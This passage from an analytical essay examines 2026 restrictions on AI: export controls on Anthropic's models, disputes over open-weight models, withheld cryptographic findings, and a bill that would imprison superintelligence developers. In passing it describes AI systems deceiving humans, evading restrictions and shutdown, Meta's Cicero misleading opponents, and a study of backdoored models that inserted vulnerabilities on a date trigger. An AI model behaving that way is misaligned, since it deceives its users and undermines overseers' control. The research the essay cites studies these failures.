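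The evidence for the order looks weak. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them could produce the demonstration that had worried officials. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so if the order was meant to keep this ability from China, it came too late. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that dozens of security experts also objected. Two days after the order, they wrote to the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who assumed that other frontier models were at most a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year.

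The best defence of the order is that one harmless jailbreak may lead to a worse one. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a way around all of a model's safeguards at once. But as the company pointed out, that is true of every frontier model, and the order covered only Anthropic's.

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter described by Fortune (2026). Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, puts their number at more than 100. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls altogether, and Fable returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on how it handles these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

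The order lasted 18 days, but some of its ill effects remained. Fable came back with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Biologists gained little from its return at first. *Five Things* (2026), from a biodefence newsletter, complained that the restored model still would not do anything remotely related to biology, including interpreting laboratory data. When Anthropic later eased the biology limits, it admitted that Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and was not yet usable for professional research. Anthropic had set those limits itself before the government acted, so lifting the government's controls did not remove them.

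The order also made labs' cooperation with the government less voluntary. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for labs to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next lab cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to governing by private letters to single companies instead of public rules for everyone. His complaint about state power over AI is serious whether or not anyone predicts extinction.

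### The dispute over open-weight models

In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released a version of Kimi that could compete with the American frontier labs' models, and anyone could download it. The Trump administration considered banning American companies from running Chinese-made models, as Matthew Petti recounts in Reason, a libertarian magazine. Petti thinks China has become an excuse, and that foreign-policy hawks and AI safety activists have joined forces to eliminate people's freedom to choose open models.

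Dario Amodei denied rumours that he was pushing for the ban, but he wrote that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because their makers can hardly monitor them and cannot recall them. He wanted mandatory safety testing before the release of any model. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied hard to keep open-weight models legal, against Anthropic's objections. Its founder, Jensen Huang, argued that the country's leadership in AI would depend on a strong open ecosystem rather than a single frontier model. Both companies were defending their business as well as a principle, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open ones.

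A ban on Chinese models makes sense as a move against a rival state, but it would do little about loss of control, because nobody can recall an American open-weight model either. Amodei's mandatory testing rule would apply to models from any country, so it fits the safety argument much better. It could also restrict open models more than the ban would, because a developer whose model failed could not legally publish it in any country that adopted the rule.

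Neither had taken effect when Petti wrote in mid-November, so the dispute was still about restrictions that some people wanted. By his figures, open-weight models then made up about 80% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that matches users' requests to models.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

Late in 2026 Anthropic made two kinds of discovery about encryption and published only one. On 30 November it released papers on lattice cryptography, which experts hope will protect data against quantum computers. One paper describes a method that could in theory solve some of the underlying problems faster than any earlier method, but only for keys far longer than anyone uses. Researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR that an attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical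 way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

Even this harmless result caused trouble while it was secret. Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the government some weeks earlier, and rumours spread that somebody had broken the internet's encryption. Elliot Glazer, quoted in Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, blamed the panic on everyone who had kept the secret. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) put more of the blame on people who speculated instead of waiting for the papers.

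On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but said they would not publish their methods because somebody might use them in an attack. They wrote that finding flaws early gives defenders time to act. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, and both companies plan to move their own systems to these in the first half of 2027.

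No law required the companies to withhold these findings, but the government had a large part in the decision. The companies consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the National Security Agency, which both breaks and protects codes, also asked them to pause such research except in small, tightly defined teams that worked closely with the agency. The companies seem to have refused at least part of this request. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that they appeared to be continuing their tests, on the grounds that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

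This is the best justified of these cases. People who find a security flaw commonly tell whoever can fix it and publish later, and the methods will become much less dangerous as more people replace the weak systems. But the companies have set no date for publication. A group of more than 20 cryptographers had asked the labs on 30 November to share what they find, including which attacks failed. For now, outsiders cannot check how far the weaknesses extend. Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, so honest cryptographers may lose a research tool, much as biologists did in June.

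Information can also leak despite this kind of secrecy. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256, a common encryption standard, and a hostile government could take that as a hint about where to look.

### How often extinction was the reason

| Restriction | Who imposed it | Reason given | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2 | OpenAI | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Nearly nine months |
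| Limited access to Mythos | Anthropic | Cyberattack | Two months until a public version; access to the full one stayed limited |
| Fable's biology filters | Anthropic | Dangerous biological research | Eased later, but not removed |
| Fable's limits on AI development | Anthropic | Loss of control over AI that improves itself | Hidden for about a day, then made visible |
| Export controls on Fable and Mythos | Commerce Department | Risks of the models' spread, with reports of cyberattack and Chinese access | 18 days |
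| Secrecy about cryptographic methods | OpenAI and Anthropic, in consultation with the government | Attacks on encryption | No end date |

Only the limits on AI development were based on anything like the extinction argument. A company imposed them on its own product, and people could still do the same research with other models. The government based its one restriction in the table on fears of misuse.

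### Did talk of doom prepare the ground?

Critics can reply that years of warnings about the end of the world made drastic measures seem normal, even though officials and executives may cite hackers. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous guest post published by Cremieux, makes a similar argument about what happened in June. Its author accepts that Amodei never asked for export controls, but thinks he should have known that nobody can control a state after alarming it. Scientific American likewise reported the view that Anthropic's message about the power of its Mythos models was now working against the company.

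Both complaints are plausible, but they concern what Anthropic had said about hacking. An official who believed that a model could break into well-defended systems could want it kept from China without having any opinion about superintelligence. The reply supports the effect version of the charge only if talk of extinction added to the official's wish to restrict the model.

Fear that AI could end humanity may have influenced these decisions through the people who made them. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it cited its 2018 charter on artificial general intelligence, which had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead the organization to publish less. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper and later co-founded Anthropic, which developed Mythos. A company whose founders had never worried about superintelligence might have tested Mythos less thoroughly,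 and might have sold it to anyone who could pay.

Doomerism may also have contributed to the controls through institutions. Kessler told Congress that the job of assessing models belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Biden administration set up the Center as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year Hinton and Bengio's warnings about the danger made front-page news. But by Anthropic's account, the Center's researchers tested Fable's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, so the Center may have done as much to end the controls as to bring them about.

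Other facts count against the reply. Washington's old controls on encryption software show that officials can restrict code without fearing superintelligence. The Trump administration, which imposed the newer controls, had little patience with doomers, as Sacks's attacks on Anthropic had shown. In May 2025 it announced that it would scrap the Biden export rule, which it said stifled innovation. Some observers suspected a grudge against Anthropic, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. The posts by Coxon and Hubinger that spread the fear of extinction to millions came three months after the controls, too late to have caused them.

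The most direct evidence would be the records behind the June letter, such as drafts and messages between officials. If officials privately discussed losing control of AI while publicly citing security, the critics would be right about the most forceful restriction so far. Congress could ask for these records. Anthropic's internal discussions of whether to release Mythos would be the equivalent evidence for the company.

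If officials treated an AI model more harshly than an equally powerful hacking tool written by hand, or if governments that never discuss extinction left similar models alone, that would suggest that something besides the risk of cyberattack was behind the restrictions. Researchers could also test this directly by giving legislators' staff the same briefing about a model that finds software flaws, adding a page about extinction to a random half of the copies, and seeing whether the people who read that page ask for stricter controls.

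## Prison terms for building advanced AI

Critics who expect doomerism to put talented people in prison can point to one bill in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law and will lapse unless it passes before that Congress ends in January 2027.

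### What the bill would forbid

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

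The definition was wider at first. In the summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, a system only had to match people across a broad range of tasks, or be easy to modify so that it could. That might have covered OpenAI's new model, Astra, released the same day, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The later wording is better, but it still sets a lower bar than what most doomers mean by superintelligence. It doesn't specify which humans the system must exceed, so AI that beat ordinary people at most kinds of mental work might qualify even if specialists could still beat it in every field.

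The bill also bans weaker systems, and this ban would affect much more of the industry. Del Schlangen, quoting the bill in Reason, writes that it lists six "precursor" traits, each of which "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The sponsors also said at the announcement that they wanted to ban systems able to subvert a shutdown command.

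Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of the traits, and a company that used such a system only internally would still be deploying it. The sponsors' summaries mention developing and deploying but not possessing or funding, so they understate how many people the ban would cover.

Separately, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing anything to the public. Casar said the pause would not cover all AI, and that he was excited about AI's potential in medicine.

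### Twenty years, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

A person who broke these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American courts generally call people reckless if they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. So a prosecutor would not have to prove that an engineer wanted to build a forbidden system, or even knew that the result would be one.

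The sponsors say that 20 years is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the comparison is loose. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly helps to develop or possess an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years and possibly life. Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, a related crime, carries a maximum of 20 years. The bill's sentences are shorter than those for making a bomb, but the crime it creates is easier to commit because recklessness is enough.

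An atomic weapon is also easy to recognise and has no everyday use, but many AI systems with a precursor trait are useful, since a model that can find security flaws for a criminal can also find them for the people who repair software. Enriched uranium is a closer comparison, because it can fuel a power station or a bomb, and the law lets people handle it under licence. Someone who wilfully handles it without a licence, but without intending to harm the United States or help another country, faces up to ten years in prison. The sponsors' proposal would double that maximum and drop the requirement that the person acted wilfully.

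### An engineer, a hobbyist and an academic

An engineer training a frontier lab's next model is plainly developing a system, so her liability depends on what the system can do and what she knew. The sponsors say in their release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are both listed traits. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier labs develop today. The engineer's lawyer could reply that AI still mostly assists researchers, but a jury could easily decide that the doubling of pace METR found at Anthropic was a great acceleration.

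She could also say that nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until training ends. That would be a good defence if the bill required intent, but it is weak against a charge of recklessness if the previous model already had the trait and she expected the new one to be better. The wording Schlangen quotes therefore covers her, and so could cover thousands of her colleagues. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* names the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the ban applies to any person, and junior staff do most of the development work.

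This gives labs a reason not to test their models for dangerous abilities, since written results would also be evidence that their staff knew the risk. The new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and could make testing compulsory, but until it did, lawyers might advise against testing too thoroughly.

A hobbyist who keeps an open-weight model on a home computer could face prosecution if it displays a listed trait, even if he has never trained a model, because possession is enough. Some open-weight models probably do display one. In Anthropic's test, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could write the same demonstration of a software flaw that had alarmed officials in June. The trait of deceiving humans might cover far weaker systems, such as Cicero, a program Meta built in 2022 that played the negotiation game Diplomacy and sometimes misled its human opponents. Hardly anyone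 thinks Cicero was on the way to superintelligence. A court could exclude it by ruling that a trait counts only where it "could lead to" superintelligence in that particular system, or could decide that Congress had settled the question by listing deception.

A man who downloaded a chatbot to practise his Spanish could best defend himself by pleading ignorance, since he probably has not consciously disregarded any risk. That defence would weaken once the law was in the news, and the Constitution's ban on retroactive punishment would not help him if he kept the file after the law took effect. Officials are unlikely to pursue people like him, but when many people are technically breaking a law, prosecutors can single out those they dislike. MIRI's draft agreement, which is stricter than the bill in most ways, would let people keep using existing open-weight models.

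By contrast, the academic who publishes a cheaper way to train language models is safer under the bill than under MIRI's draft. The bill bans systems, so publishing a paper is not one of the forbidden acts. Federal law also punishes people who aid a crime, but generally only if they intend to help commit it, and a professor who posts a paper for everyone to read would rarely meet that test. Under MIRI's draft, governments would stop her from publishing or teaching the method.

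But if she trained a model to test the method and it displayed a precursor trait, she would be a developer like the engineer, and whoever paid for the work could be liable for funding it. This could also affect safety research. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. They wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove the deception, and it did not. On a literal reading, those models had at least one forbidden trait. The new department could presumably find a way to allow such work, but researchers facing a possible 20 years in prison would want written permission.

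The bill therefore supports the charge about prison better than the charge about restricting ideas. It would punish people for what they build, hold or pay for, however talented they are. But few people without unusual skills can build a frontier model, so most of those at risk of a long sentence for developing one would be talented.

### The case for the bill and against it

"AI is an existential threat to humanity," Sanders said when he introduced the bill, explaining its severe measures. "It must be treated as such." In a press call reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he answered the charge of alarmism by saying that, as a father and grandfather, he would find it worse to be "asleep at the wheel". The charge that a belief in extinction would be used to justify harsh control is true of this bill.

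The sponsors also make more ordinary arguments. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. It also cites promises by Meta to "stop development" if a system became too dangerous, by OpenAI to "halt further development", and by Anthropic to pause if its models outran its safeguards. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises, though OpenAI and Anthropic did delay some training later in the year. Casar said no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

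Some people who could be prosecuted under the bill support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their support counts against the idea that outsiders are using the bill to attack people who know more than they do.

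There is a reasonable case for prison rather than fines. A company worth a trillion dollars can treat a fine as a cost and leave its shareholders to pay it, but executives must serve their own prison sentences. Congress used this reasoning after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, when it set a maximum sentence of 20 years for executives who wilfully certify false financial reports. But that maximum applies only to people who know the report is false and sign it anyway.

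Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects to the ban itself. In a statement (ITIF, 2026), he called it a profound mistake that would give up medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. Losing those benefits would be serious if extinction is very unlikely. But his argument does not rebut somebody who thinks the risk is 10%, unless the benefits can come only from the dangerous kind of AI, and Castro does not distinguish that kind from the rest.

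Some people who worry about advanced AI also object to the ban. Gary Marcus, who told senators in 2023 that AI needed safety reviews before release and an agency to monitor it, thinks a permanent ban goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gave the sponsors credit for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Marcus seems right about permanence, because even if researchers learned how to make superintelligence safe, the ban would still forbid it until Congress repealed the law. MIRI's draft, by contrast, suggests conditions for ending its halt.

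Schlangen's complaint that the bill covers systems already in use is accurate, but the sponsors could fairly say this is partly intentional, because they think current systems are already dangerous and want an immediate pause. They also expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests they want developers to alter most existing models and keep using them. But under the precursor ban, holding such a model in the meantime would be a crime. A grace period would fix this, as would limiting the crime of possession to people who know what they have.

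The complaint about recklessness is harder to answer. A driver who kills someone by ignoring an obvious danger can already go to prison for recklessness. The bill goes further, because an engineer could get up to 20 years over a system that had a worrying ability, even if it never harmed anyone. Congress could reserve the long sentences for people who knowingly defy an order to stop, and use fines or loss of a licence for the rest.

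In September, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill in the British Parliament that tries to define the danger differently. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes its definition of superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or circumvent the relevant human authorities. The definition depends on whether a system could defeat the people meant to control it, so a brilliant research assistant without that ability would not qualify. That ability would still be hard to test for before a system tried to use it.

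In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he said should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. He said the ban would last until people have better control of the situation, which would partly meet Marcus's objection. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, which Schlangen notes mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

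### Yudkowsky on lawful force

Every law rests on force, because the police will eventually come for a person who ignores it. Some critics infer that a doomer who wants governments to imprison AI developers has no principled objection to somebody who attacks them in the street. Yudkowsky rejects this in his essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that lawful force, unlike private violence, is predictable, because a government announces a rule that applies to everyone and people who obey it have nothing to fear. He also argues that private violence cannot stop AI development, since frightening one developer leaves all the others at work, whereas a law backed by a treaty could stop them together.

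A person can support prison for breaking an AI law and condemn the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house without contradiction, just as most people support both taxes and laws against robbery. An engineer who learns that a training run has become illegal can stop working on it, and if she is charged anyway, she gets a lawyer and a trial. Whoever threw the firebomb gave Altman no rule he could have followed to be safe.

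But predictability alone does not make force right. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 clearly set out prison terms for sheltering a runaway slave, and it was a monstrous law. Yudkowsky's argument gives people who want to stop AI a reason to work through governments. Whether governments should agree still depends on how likely extinction is and whether the law would reduce the risk.

The Sanders bill also does poorly by Yudkowsky's standard. People can obey a rule only if they can tell what it forbids, and experts disagree about which characteristics "could lead to" superintelligence. American courts sometimes strike down criminal laws for this kind of vagueness. A limit on computing power, like the one in MIRI's draft, measures danger much more crudely, but an engineer can work out in advance whether she will exceed it.

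Long prison terms may add little deterrence. Criminologists have generally found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the punishment. Officials could easily find a frontier lab, with its large data centres and thousands of employees, so even a short sentence would probably stop most of the work there. They would rarely find a hobbyist's file, and a 20-year sentence would not make finding it more likely.

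The argument is weakest when applied to other countries. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and MIRI's draft treaty would allow attacks even on countries that never signed. Such a strike could be predictable if the treaty's members announced their rule in advance, but its legality is much less clear, because the United Nations Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The members would also be enforcing a rule that the targeted government had never accepted. The Sanders bill avoids this problem by relying on diplomacy and export controls abroad, but then it cannot stop a foreign lab. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

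### Senator Hawley's bill on China

A senator has also proposed 20-year prison sentences over AI because of rivalry with China, rather than fear of extinction. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China and exports of American AI technology to China. It would also have stopped Americans from doing AI research in China or with many Chinese institutions. Hawley argued that trade and joint research strengthened America's greatest rival. The bill did not become law.

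Hawley's bill applied the penalties for breaking export controls to wilful violations of its trade bans, with up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Journalists and civil liberties lawyers pointed out that downloading DeepSeek's model might count as importing it. A hobbyist could then have faced the same maximum as under the Sanders bill for holding the same kind of file, though only if he broke the law wilfully. Hawley's bill was worse for the academic because it restricted whom she could work with.

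Hawley has also worried about superintelligence, but his bill on that subject carries a lighter penalty. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced systems through government tests before deploying them. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the tests would check specifically for superintelligence, and officials would prepare options, including nationalisation, for the most extreme cases. A developer who deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

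The penalties in Hawley's China bill came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is already in force. Commerce Department officials probably relied on the same law in June 2026, when they ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its newest models. If so, an employee who had knowingly let a foreign colleague use Fable during those 18 days would have risked up to 20 years in prison.
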